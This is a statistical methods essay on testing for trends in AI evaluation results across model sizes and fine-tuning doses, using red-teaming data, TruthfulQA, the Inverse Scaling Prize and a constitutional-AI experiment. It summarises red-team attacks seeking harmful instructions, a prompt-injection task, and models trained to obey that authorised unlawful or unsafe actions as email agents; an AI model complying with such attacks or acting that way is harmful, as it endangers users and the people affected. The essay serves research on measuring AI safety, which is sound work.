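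For the other measure, the preference model scored every response in a conversation for harmlessness, and Ganguli and colleagues gave the conversation the score of its most harmful response. On this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased, while the trend was flat for the other three versions.

I would not put much weight on the RLHF trend by itself.

These models were trained to maximise scores of the same kind, so some improvement on this measure is expected whether or not people would find the responses safer. The workers' ratings show no matching decline.

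In the rejection-sampling and RLHF versions, each chat model was paired with a preference model of the same size. The RLHF trend could therefore come from a larger chat model, a better preference model, or both. Ganguli and colleagues call this pairing arbitrary and note that a 2.7B chat model could have been paired with the 52B preference model instead. Using one preference model for all three chat models would have isolated the effect of chat-model size.

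Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the method of attack, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling protocol can change the harm rate even if the model stays the same.

### Turning a rating into yes or no

The Cochran–Armitage test needs a binary outcome, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off on the 0–4 scale, and that choice can determine the result. In this invented example, workers make 400 attacks on each of three model sizes, and the test uses evenly spaced weights.

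| Rating that counts as harmful | Small | Middle | Large | Z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 205 | 190 | 175 | −2.12 | 0.034 |
| 2 or more | 172 | 165 | 158 | −1.01 | 0.31 |
| 3 or more | 140 | 140 | 140 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 only | 60 | 75 | 90 | 2.72 | 0.007 |

The same ratings can show a significant fall, no trend or a significant rise, depending on how they are analyzed. Larger models resist more attacks completely, but when they fail, they fail badly more often. These changes nearly cancel out in the average rating, which moves only from 1.44 to 1.41. Ganguli and colleagues found a flat average for self-rated success, but that doesn't rule out a trend in the most serious failures.

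The choice of cut-off also changes the harm rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied two cut-offs to the same 1–5 scores from an automated judge. Counting scores of 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. On a 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because most scores were near the ends of the scale. The workers' ratings in the Anthropic data also peak at 0 and 4, so the cut-off may matter less there than in the invented example.

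Toxicologists have the same problem with tissue damage in fish, which pathologists often grade from 0 to 4. In *Statistical analysis of histopathological endpoints*, Green, Springer and colleagues (2014) criticise both averaging the grades as if they were quantities and recording only whether damage is present. They propose running a trend test at each cut-off, with a correction for fish that share a tank. An OECD fish-testing guideline (2015) refers readers to this method for severity scores.

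A simulated data set in Bayer's *Example RSCABS*, a guide to software for the method, shows why one cut-off may not be enough. $Z$ is 0.94 when any damage counts as "yes", but 2.16 when only grades of 2 or more count, with a one-sided p-value of 0.015. An analyst who tries all three cut-offs and reports the best result should correct for multiple tests, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.046. For a single confirmatory test, it is simpler to prespecify one cut-off.

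### How well raters agree

Ganguli and colleagues checked the workers' ratings by having three reviewers rate 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B RLHF model. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when ratings were reduced to success (3 or more) or failure. Among the three reviewers alone, kappa on the binary ratings was 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as poor to fair.

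Rating errors weaken the observed trend if they are equally common at every model size. Suppose the true harm rates are 30%, 35% and 40%, and the judge recognises 80% of harmful outputs but also flags 10% of harmless ones. The observed rates would be 31%, 34.5% and 38%. This slope is 30% smaller, so the test would need about twice as many trials for the same power. The test would still be valid, because equal true rates would produce equal observed rates.

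Errors that vary with model size are worse because they can create a trend. If the true rate is 35% at every size, but the judge recognises 80% of harmful outputs from the small model and 90% from the large one, the observed rate rises from 34.5% to 38%. This could easily happen with human raters. Some attacks asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether the workers knew enough to evaluate the answers. A larger model's wrong instructions may sound more convincing. The review can't show whether this happened, because both samples came from 52B models.

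### Clustering within workers

About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers, who averaged roughly 620 attacks each. Some workers were much better at red teaming than others, and some reused a template, such as asking for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. Attacks by the same worker are therefore more alike than attacks by different workers.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Here each worker is a cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance when every cluster has $m$ trials:

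$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 attacks per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.95} \approx 1.40$, so a $Z$ of 2.6 falls to 1.86, which is no longer significant in a two-sided test.

A correlation of 0.05 is modest compared with the 0.258 that Żatuchin (2026) found within prompts in *Who Gets Named*, a study of how often AI models recommend a named professional. With 20 responses to each prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

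For the 50 busiest workers in the Anthropic data, even a correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of about 32, so their roughly 31,000 attacks would be equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones. But this calculation assumes that each worker attacked only one model size.

### When the same workers attack every size

If a skilled worker attacks all three model sizes equally often, the worker's skill raises the success rate at each size and largely cancels out of the trend. The usual design effect is then far too large a correction.

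Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derive a more general formula for medical studies that compare two groups of patients across several hospitals:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (S-1)\rho$$

$S$ measures how much the mix of the two groups differs between hospitals. In their example with ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 0.91 when every hospital has nearly the same mix, and 4.28 when each hospital has patients from only one group.

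Their formula is for a continuous outcome, but the same algebra works approximately for the trend statistic. Write $t_a$ for the weight of the model size in attack $a$. A worker's skill enters $T$ multiplied by the sum of $t_a - \bar t$ over that worker's attacks, which gives

$$S = \frac{\sum_{\text{workers}} \left(\sum_{a} (t_a - \bar t)\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{all attacks}} (t_a - \bar t)^2}$$

where the inner sum covers one worker's attacks. If all of a worker's attacks are on one size, $S$ equals $m$ and the formula reduces to the usual one. If every worker has the same mix of sizes, the inner sums are zero and the design effect is $1-\rho$. The table gives the results for 20 attacks per worker and a correlation of 0.05.

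| How workers meet the sizes | S | Design effect | A Z of 2.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One size per worker | 20 | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| A new random size for each set of five attacks | about 5 | 1.20 | 2.37 |
| A new random size for each attack | about 1 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| The same mix of sizes for every worker | 0 | 0.95 | 2.67 |

Which row applies to the Anthropic data depends on how workers were assigned to models. Ganguli and colleagues write that the assignment was random and that workers didn't know which model they were attacking. This wording doesn't make clear whether a worker got a new model for each conversation, for each set of five, or less often. The twelve models also can't all have been available from the start, because the rejection-sampling and RLHF models depended on data from earlier attacks. If different sizes became available at different times, workers' growing experience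 could look like an effect of size. The public data include an anonymous identifier for each worker, so an analyst can at least count how many attacks each worker made on each size and calculate $S$.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that different workers attacked different models in different ways. To check whether this mattered, they ran a regression that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for the recruitment platform and for how harmful the worker's stated plan was. The main results for both outcomes held, so it is unlikely that a few skilled workers who happened to get certain sizes produced the RLHF trend. The regression doesn't account for workers whose advantage depends on model size, such as one with a trick that works only on large models. That kind of skill would still affect the comparison between sizes even if every worker attacked every size.

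Difficulty can cancel out in the same way when every model gets the same prompts. The Anthropic transcripts are now also used this way. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page lists 995 items from them, with results for 81 models.

### Repairs for clustered data

The Rao–Scott adjustment is the simplest correction for clustering. For each level, the analyst calculates the design effect, which is the ratio of the actual variance between clusters to the variance that independent trials would produce. The analyst divides both the number of trials and the number of "yes" outcomes by that level's design effect, then runs the ordinary trend test. Rao and Scott point out that any standard program for independent binary data can analyze the adjusted counts.

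A second simulated example from Bayer has four dose groups of 24 fish, with 7, 9, 15 and 20 damaged fish. The ordinary test gives $Z$ = 4.12. In the control group, all seven damaged fish are in two of the four tanks, which gives a design effect of 3.43 and reduces the group's effective size from 24 fish to 7. The other groups need no adjustment, and $Z$ falls to 3.57.

This method suits fish, which stay in one tank at one dose, better than workers who attack models of several sizes, because it treats each level separately and doesn't account for the cancellation between levels. Bayer's version also keeps every design effect at 1 or above. The method fails when a level has no "yes" outcomes, which can happen with rare harms.

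A mixed model, the kind of regression Ganguli and colleagues used, can account for workers who attack models of several sizes. For a binary outcome, it would be a logistic regression with a random baseline for each worker. Accounting for clusters, here the workers, can also increase power. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* calculates that ignoring hospitals in a trial designed for 80% power lowers power by 4.3 percentage points at a correlation of 0.10 and by 12.1 points at 0.25.

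The usual mixed model assumes that attacks by the same worker are equally correlated for all workers. This assumption is doubtful when some workers repeat a template and others write a new attack each time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the mixed model's results with standard errors calculated directly from the clusters, because a disagreement can reveal this problem.

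Permutation, the shuffling method used on the migraine data, avoids modelling the correlation. The analyst has to shuffle the size labels between the same units to which sizes were originally assigned. If each worker attacked one size, the analyst shuffles labels between workers. If each set of five conversations got a random size, the analyst shuffles labels between sets, preferably within the same worker and period. In either case, shuffling labels between individual attacks would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

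Another option is the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the trend changes. Haulk, Richardson and Soriano (2026), in *Testing for Trends in Online Experiments*, tested it on 1,000 YouTube experiments in which both groups of users got the same treatment. They followed the same clusters of users for 14 days, much as one worker might attack every model size. The ordinary standard error for the trend was 43% too large in one analysis and 21% too small in another that adjusted for users' earlier behaviour. The jackknife standard error was within 2% both times. For the Anthropic data, the jackknife would also show whether the result depends on one or two very active workers.

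With few workers, it may be safer to summarise each worker's results as a single number. Thompson (2022) notes that analysing one summary per cluster controls false positives even when there are few clusters. If every worker attacks every model size, the analyst can calculate a slope for each worker and use a t-test to check whether the average slope differs from zero. This also allows for workers who are especially good at attacking large models, because their steeper slopes add to the variation that the t-test measures.

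## TruthfulQA and the same questions put to every size

Trials are matched when researchers put the same prompts to every model size. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions. They tested four families of language models and found that the larger models were generally less truthful. The models are now obsolete, but the results by size are public and show how matching affects a trend test.

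The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and most invite a false answer that people often repeat. One question is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the superstition an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the model's training text. A larger model fits that text better, so they expected it to produce more imitative falsehoods.

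The four model families were OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-2, GPT-Neo/J, an open variant of GPT-3, and UnifiedQA, which was fine-tuned to answer questions. Each model gave one answer per question at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely next token, so a second run should give the same answers. Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves without seeing which model had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a truth score between 0 and 1 that they had fixed beforehand, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as true. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false.

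### The trend in false answers

For the trend test, a false answer counts as harmful. The appendix to TruthfulQA lists GPT-3's share of true answers as 37.0%, 31.9%, 23.6% and 20.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. Out of 817 questions, that makes 515, 556, 624 and 650 false answers. If the rate were the same at every size, each model would give 586.25 false answers, so the excesses are −71.25, −30.25, 37.75 and 63.75. With rank weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, $T$ is 236.5, its standard error is 28.8, and $Z$ is 8.22.

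The earlier comparison of three weightings used these same four sizes. The choice of weights matters little here, because log-parameter weights give 7.82 and raw-parameter weights give 5.91. The table uses rank weights for every family.

| Family | Sizes | False answers | Z | Departure from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B | 63.0%, 68.1%, 76.4%, 79.6% | 8.22 | 1.8 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6B | 56.4%, 62.1%, 60.0%, 73.2% | 6.38 | 14.3 |
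| GPT-2 | 117M, 1.5B | 64.6%, 70.7% | 2.64 | – |
| UnifiedQA | 60M, 220M, 770M, 2.8B | 42.0%, 43.1%, 50.3%, 46.0% | 2.48 | 7.5 |

All four trends are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but only GPT-3 shows a steady rise. Tests for departure from a linear trend, each on two degrees of freedom, give p-values of 0.0008 for GPT-Neo/J and 0.02 for UnifiedQA.

### Each question as its own stratum

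The ordinary formula treats GPT-3's 3,268 answers as independent trials. They aren't independent, because the questions range from ones that mislead nearly every model to ones that mislead almost none. When the largest model from each of the four families was tested, all four answered falsely on 26.2% of the questions and all four answered truthfully on 4.2%. If their answers had been independent, with the same overall rates, those figures would have been about 19% and 1%.

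A matched test compares the sizes within each question and then adds up the results. Each question is a stratum, a group in which the analyst makes the comparison separately. (Developers can also serve as strata when a test pools several families.)

Take a question that $s$ of the $K$ sizes answer falsely. If size makes no difference, any $s$ of the $K$ sizes are equally likely to be the ones that fail. The question's contribution to the trend is then the sum of $s$ weights drawn at random, without replacement, from the $K$ weights. That sum has mean $s\bar t$. Drawing with replacement would give it a variance of $s$ times the variance of the weights, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2$. Drawing without replacement multiplies this by $(K-s)/(K-1)$, so the question contributes

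$$\frac{s(K-s)}{K(K-1)}\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2$$

The matched variance is the sum of these contributions over all questions, and $T$ doesn't change. A question that every size gets right, or every size gets wrong, contributes nothing to the variance because its outcomes can be arranged in only one way.

### An example with 100 prompts

Suppose a developer puts 100 prompts to a small, a middle and a large model, with weights 0, 1 and 2.

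| Harmful outputs from | Prompts | Contribution to T | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sizes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No size | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| The large model only | 8 | +8 | 5.33 |
| The middle and large models | 4 | +4 | 2.67 |
| The small model only | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | 10 |

The harm rates are 13%, 14% and 22%. The ordinary formula gives a variance of 27.3, so $Z$ is 9/5.23, or 1.72, with a two-sided p-value of 0.085. The matched variance is 10, so $Z$ is 9/3.16, or 2.85, with p = 0.004. The sizes differ on only 15 prompts, so the normal approximation is rough here. Counting every possible arrangement of those 15 prompts gives p = 0.006.

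The ordinary test overstates the uncertainty in the trend because it counts differences in difficulty between prompts as noise. These differences cancel out of the trend when every size gets the same prompts, as differences in workers' skill do when every worker attacks every size. The design effect in this example is 0.37. Clustering within a level instead makes the ordinary test understate the uncertainty.

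Matching by question gives the same gain with real data from TruthfulQA. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared a Llama model's normal answers with answers it had criticised and revised. Revision raised the share of true and informative answers from 61.1% to 64.1%. An unmatched comparison of those rates would give p ≈ 0.20. But only the revised answer was true and informative on 68 questions, and only the normal answer was on 43, so the matched $Z$ is (68 − 43)/√111 = 2.37, with p = 0.018. Sun resampled the paired results and got p = 0.021.

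The matched trend test is closely related to two other tests. Cochran's Q (1950), the matched counterpart of the ordinary chi-squared test, tests for any difference between matched sets of yes-or-no outcomes and ignores the order of the sets. In the example, Q is 9.73 on two degrees of freedom. The trend accounts for 8.10 of this, and departure from the trend accounts for 1.63. Page's test (1963) ranks the outcomes within each prompt and checks whether the ranks follow a predicted order. For yes-or-no outcomes, with a correction for ties, it is the same as the matched trend test with rank weights.

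### From these prompts to other prompts

The null hypothesis of the matched test is that size makes no difference on any prompt, but a developer usually wants to know whether harm becomes more common on average over all the prompts users might send.

Harm rates can show no overall trend with model size even when size affects the responses to individual prompts. A larger model may understand a request in obscure slang that a small model can't follow, and so answer it harmfully, but it may also recognize a disguised request that fools the small model. Suppose these two kinds of prompt are equally common in a test of three models, and the first kind draws a harmful output only from the largest model and the second only from the smallest. The smallest and largest models then have the same average harm rate, but the matched formula understates the variance by a third, so a test at the 5% level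 would give a false alarm about 11% of the time.

A safer method calculates a slope for each prompt and estimates the variance from the spread of those slopes, much like using one slope per worker in the red-teaming data. In the example with 100 prompts, 12 have a slope of +½, three have −½ and 85 have zero. This gives $Z$ = 2.38 and p = 0.017, between the ordinary and matched results.

Each model's answers to TruthfulQA are deterministic, so a rerun would give the same 515 and 650 false answers, and a p-value is informative only about other questions of the same kind. The published rates don't show which questions each GPT-3 model got wrong, but whatever the pattern, the matched $Z$ is at least 7.2 and the $Z$ from one slope per question is at least 5.3. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the GPT-3 trend. The choice of questions and the definition of a true answer are more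 serious concerns, and neither affects the variance formula.

### Questions filtered against the largest model

Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in two batches. They tested the first on the 175B GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly over several random samples, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model.

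Filtering questions against one model size can create a trend where none exists. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 300 of 600 candidate questions falsely, and 200 of those questions are the same. Dropping the 300 that the large model gets right leaves 300 questions. The large model answers all of them falsely and the small model 200, so their rates of false answers rise from 50% each to 100% and 67%. Matching the answers by question would make this false trend look more convincing, because the large model is now the one that answers falsely on every question where the two differ.

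The actual filter was milder because it kept questions that the model got right only some of the time. Lin and colleagues report the average truth score for all the questions and for the unfiltered questions, and subtraction gives the score for the filtered ones.

| Average truth score, GPT-3 | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered questions (437) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
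| Unfiltered questions (380) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

From 6.7B to 175B parameters, the score falls by about a third on the filtered questions but rises slightly on the unfiltered ones. The apparent fall in truthfulness over this last increase in size therefore comes entirely from questions selected to be hard for the 175B model.

The overall trend still holds. With rank weights, treating one minus the average score as the rate of false answers gives $Z$ of about 5.7 for the filtered questions and 3.2 for the unfiltered ones. This approximation is conservative, because scores between 0 and 1 vary no more than yes-or-no outcomes with the same average. With raw-parameter weights, which mostly compare the 175B model with the other three, the unfiltered questions give only 1.3.

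The GPT-Neo/J models are a partial check, because Lin and colleagues didn't use them to filter questions. On the unfiltered questions, their average score falls from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.29 for the largest. But their training text resembles GPT-3's, so questions selected using GPT-3 may also be unusually hard for the largest GPT-Neo/J model. The unfiltered questions also still reflect what their writers had learned from testing the 175B model.

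Selecting prompts after seeing the results for every size is worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each of five benchmarks, on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The average effect is very large, at 1.34 standard deviations, but choosing problems because they show an effect makes it look larger than it is. A developer can avoid this by choosing prompts before running any model in the family, or by filtering them against a model from outside the family.

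### True answers that say nothing

The smallest GPT-3 model's reply about the mirror counts as true, although it gives the user no information. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. Together, the two judgements divide GPT-3's answers as follows.

| Share of GPT-3's answers | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 63.0% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
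| True but uninformative | 22.8% | 12.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| True and informative | 14.2% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 18.2% |

True but uninformative answers fall by 20.6 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. False answers rise by 16.6 points, and answers that are both true and informative rise by 4 points. The 4-point rise is itself a significant trend ($Z$ = 2.03).

The share of informative answers that are false barely changes with model size (80%, 78%, 80% and 81%), and the trend test on those answers gives $Z$ = 0.83. Much of the small models' apparent truthfulness came from uninformative answers.

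Imitation may still play a part. The small model gave informative answers to only 73% of the questions, and those may be easier or harder than the rest, so comparing only informative answers no longer compares the sizes on the same questions. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question, such as asking where chocolate chip cookies come from instead of fortune cookies. The larger models were more truthful on these control questions, so their falsehoods on the original questions probably don't come from trouble with the wording. Paraphrasing the original questions also made little difference to the results.

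Prompting can change truthfulness in the same way. A prompt that told the 175B model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that was both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Sun found a similar trade-off with contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's word choices by subtracting those of a weaker model. Strengthening the adjustment raised truthfulness from 84% to 93% but cut informativeness from 76% to 42%.

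The judge in a test of harmful outputs should record refusals, harmless answers and unusable answers separately, so that garbled answers don't count as safe. The developer can still prespecify a yes-or-no outcome for the trend test, but should report how the other categories change with size. A rise in harm that matches a fall in unusable answers is a real increase in risk to users, but weak evidence that larger models are more disposed to cause harm.

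### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling is a decline in performance as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more tasks that show it, with a top prize of $100,000. Of the 99 submissions, eleven won third prizes of $5,000. None met the criteria for a larger award, in part because the organisers weren't convinced that the failures mattered enough in the real world.

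Entrants could test their tasks on GPT-3, so they might have chosen examples that exploited weaknesses specific to that model. To guard against this, McKenzie and colleagues also ran the submissions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Lin and colleagues had no such safeguard when they selected the TruthfulQA questions, although the same trend later appeared in other model families.

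McKenzie and colleagues group the winning tasks by four likely causes:

- The model repeats text it has memorised instead of following the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data, which is also how they classify the TruthfulQA result.
- It performs an easier task that resembles the real one.
- It follows a misleading pattern in the examples it is given.

The Sig Figs task asks the model to round a number to a given number of significant figures. The wrong option rounds to that number of decimal places, which is easier. Small models guess, but somewhat larger ones often round consistently to decimal places, so their accuracy falls below chance.

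### When the trend turns round

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, up to 540B parameters. As model size increased, performance on six tasks fell and then rose again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout.

On Sig Figs, accuracy was 40.8% at 1B, 37.8% at 8B, 26.8% at 62B and 59.9% at 540B. The ordinary trend test for wrong answers, using rank weights and the 20,897 examples in the released data set, gives $Z$ = 30.0 on the three smaller models, which is very strong evidence that errors increase with size. Adding the largest model changes $Z$ to −30.4, which is equally strong evidence that they decrease. Other sensible weights would not help much. Each PaLM model is about eight times the size of the one below it, so log-parameter weights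 are almost the same as ranks.

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models have learned the easier, misleading task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. The PaLM models are also flawed as a set of ordered levels, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The change from 1B to 8B therefore reflects the amount of training data as well as model size.

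The trend also depends on the prompt. Adding one solved example turned all four remaining cases of inverse scaling into a U-shaped or flat pattern. A developer should specify the exact prompt format in advance, along with the weights.

Trends can also reverse for the worse. On Prompt Injection, a task where models must ignore instructions hidden in their input, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance improved with size at first and then declined. They also tracked Anthropic models over 15 checkpoints during training. On a task that required copying text with its mistakes intact, the largest model's performance changed direction more than once. A significant trend over the tested sizes or checkpoints therefore does not reliably predict the result at the next one, even when the departure statistic is small. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks where accuracy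 falls as a model spends longer reasoning, so the amount of reasoning is another ordered variable that needs checking for trends in both directions.

### Later results on TruthfulQA

The original TruthfulQA trend has also reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that inverse scaling no longer holds even for recent models with no training after the initial stage. The post puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, close to human performance on a new version with two answer choices. It also suggests that scores depend on both a model's knowledge and its inclination to tell the truth, and that if every developer trained that inclination equally well, most of the remaining differences in scores would come from knowledge.

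Small models have improved a lot. Sun found that 61.1% of Llama-3-8B's answers and 76.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's were true and informative, using versions of both models trained to follow instructions. The 175B GPT-3 model scored 18.2% in 2021, though with human judges and a different prompt. Scores also depend on the choice of judge, and two automated judges in Sun's study rated the same Llama answers at 59% and 70%.

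More recent papers disagree about whether truthfulness still falls with size among small models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds that, in many families, truthfulness falls as reasoning improves until models reach a certain size, then rises as reasoning improves further. That size varies by a factor of 60 between families. The Phi, Gemma and Qwen3 families show no early fall at the sizes tested, perhaps because their developers selected the training data more carefully. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy rises with size in every family it tests. Its smallest Qwen2.5 model, at 0.5B, scores 22.4% on TruthfulQA, below the 26% expected from guessing, so a weak model still tends to choose the misleading answers.

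Patterns in the answer options can inflate multiple-choice scores. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could use them to reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In the benchmark team's tests, nearly all models did better on the new two-choice version, which suggests that they weren't relying much on such patterns.

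An analyst can run the matched test on newer model families starting from Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC*, which has results for 150 models on each of the 817 questions. The analyst would first have to select models that differ in size but share a training recipe.

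## A fine-tuning experiment in three doses

Models in a size family can differ in training data and safety training as well as in size. Fine-tuning experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers can train copies of one model on different amounts of the same kind of data. Each amount, or dose, is a level in the trend test. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* used this design and ran the Cochran–Armitage test on the results. In one of its series, the trend is highly significant although harm did not rise steadily. In another, harm more than doubled and then fell back, and the trend is not significant.

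### Three constitutions and two sets of prompts

The experiment used constitutional AI, a training method built around a written list of principles called a constitution. One model drafts an answer to a prompt, and another criticises the draft against the constitution and rewrites it over several rounds. The final versions become training examples. The researchers wrote three constitutions:

- The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics and tells the assistant to judge every instruction for itself.
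- The subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" and tells the assistant to obey humans and leave ultimate goals to them.
- The generic constitution asks for helpful and harmless answers.

They began with a version of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that had been trained only to be helpful. It gave harmful answers to 94.2% of the harmful requests in their test. Training it on 1,000 examples under the generic constitution made it much safer. From this safer model they trained six more, using 500 or 1,000 further examples under each constitution. Half of the further examples were ordinary helpful answers, a quarter concerned general safety, and a quarter concerned the assistant's attitude to power and human control. Because the doses of 0, 500 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, weighting by dose gives the same test as weighting by rank.

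Every model then answered two sets of prompts. The first had 240 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests on subjects such as weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each answer harmful or safe.

The second set had 779 risk prompts in 13 categories. Each prompt gave the model a statement, for example about gaining power or escaping human monitoring, and asked whether the model would say it. Agreement was the risky answer for about half the statements and disagreement for the rest, so a model couldn't score as safe just by always saying no.

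### A jump that passes as a trend

The published HarmBench percentages correspond to these counts out of 240:

| Constitution | Start | +500 | +1,000 | Z | Total chi-squared | Departure from a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 9 | 63 | 52 | 5.20 | 47.6 | 20.6 |
| Virtuous | 9 | 23 | 15 | 1.11 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Generic | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the subordinate series, $T$ is 52 − 9 = 43 and its standard error is 8.27, which gives $Z$ = 5.20. The harm rate rose from 3.8% to 26.2% with the first 500 examples and was 21.7% after 1,000. The difference between 500 and 1,000 examples has p = 0.285, so the data don't show a further change in either direction. The statistic for departure from a linear trend is 20.6 on one degree of freedom (p < 0.00001), which rules out a straight line. The paper describes the test as checking for a "monotonic (linear) trend", which conflates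 two different properties.

In the virtuous series, harmful outputs rose from 9 to 23 at the first step, an increase that is significant by itself (p = 0.017), then fell to 15. Because the middle dose drops out of $T$, the test compares only the last count, 15, with the first, 9. An analyst who reported only $Z$ = 1.11 would miss the early rise.

The evidence for that early rise is weaker than its p-value suggests. All three series start from the same count of nine harmful outputs, so an unusually low count there would tilt all three upwards. According to the paper, the experiment starts from the generic model evaluated elsewhere in the paper, where the listed harm rate is 8.3%, or 20 of 240. Outputs are partly random, so repeated evaluations can differ, but two independent sets of 240 answers would differ this much only about 4% of the time. With 20 in place of 9, the virtuous series becomes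 20, 23 and 15, and $Z$ is −0.84. The subordinate trend remains, with $Z$ = 3.74.

The ordinary formula also doesn't account for the matching of prompts across doses. The paper doesn't list which prompts each model failed on, but the counts limit the possible values of the matched $Z$. For the virtuous series, it must be between 1.07 and 1.96, and it reaches 1.96 only if the models' failures overlap as much as possible. For the subordinate series, the range is 4.7 to 7.2.

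A replication on a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, shows a similar plateau on HarmBench. A control model trained only on helpful examples complied with 11.1% of requests. Under the subordinate recipe, compliance was 16.1% after 1,000 examples and 15.4% after 2,000.

A different test of the same models points to a continuing rise. It put each model in charge of email at a fictional company and checked whether the model would authorise something an in-house expert had called unlawful or unsafe. The control did so in 17.5% of runs, and the subordinate models did so in 56.1% and then 63.0%. Each model had 2,460 runs, but these covered only ten scenarios. Treating the runs as independent gives $Z$ = 4.9 for the increase from 56.1% to 63.0%. A paired t-test on the ten scenario differences gives t = 3.3 and p = 0.01, which is much weaker evidence but still fairly good.

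### What Jonckheere's test does differently

Jonckheere's test, which the psychologist Aimable Robert Jonckheere published in 1954, is a common alternative for ordered groups and needs no weights. It compares every pair of trials from different levels. The statistic is the number of pairs in which the trial at the higher level has the higher outcome, minus the number in which it has the lower one.

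With yes-or-no outcomes, a pair counts only when one output is harmful and the other is not. Adding up the pairs gives

$$S=\sum_{i<j}(n_i x_j-n_j x_i)=\sum_j x_j\,(N_{\text{below }j}-N_{\text{above }j})$$

where $N_{\text{below }j}$ and $N_{\text{above }j}$ are the numbers of trials at lower and higher levels. The second form is a weighted sum of the harmful counts, so Jonckheere's test is a Cochran–Armitage test whose weights come from the sample sizes. When every level has the same number of trials, these are rank weights. For the subordinate series, the test gives $Z$ = 5.19 instead of 5.20, because of a tiny difference in the variance formula. It therefore does nothing to separate a jump from a steady rise.

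Unequal numbers of trials change the weights, sometimes greatly. In the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues, the largest prompted model received more than eight times as many attacks as either smaller one. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jonckheere's test would put the middle size at 0.17 only because of that imbalance. *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates* warns that rank-based tests can have low power with such uneven groups. It also notes that the Cochran–Armitage test can reject too often when group sizes are unbalanced, even in large samples.

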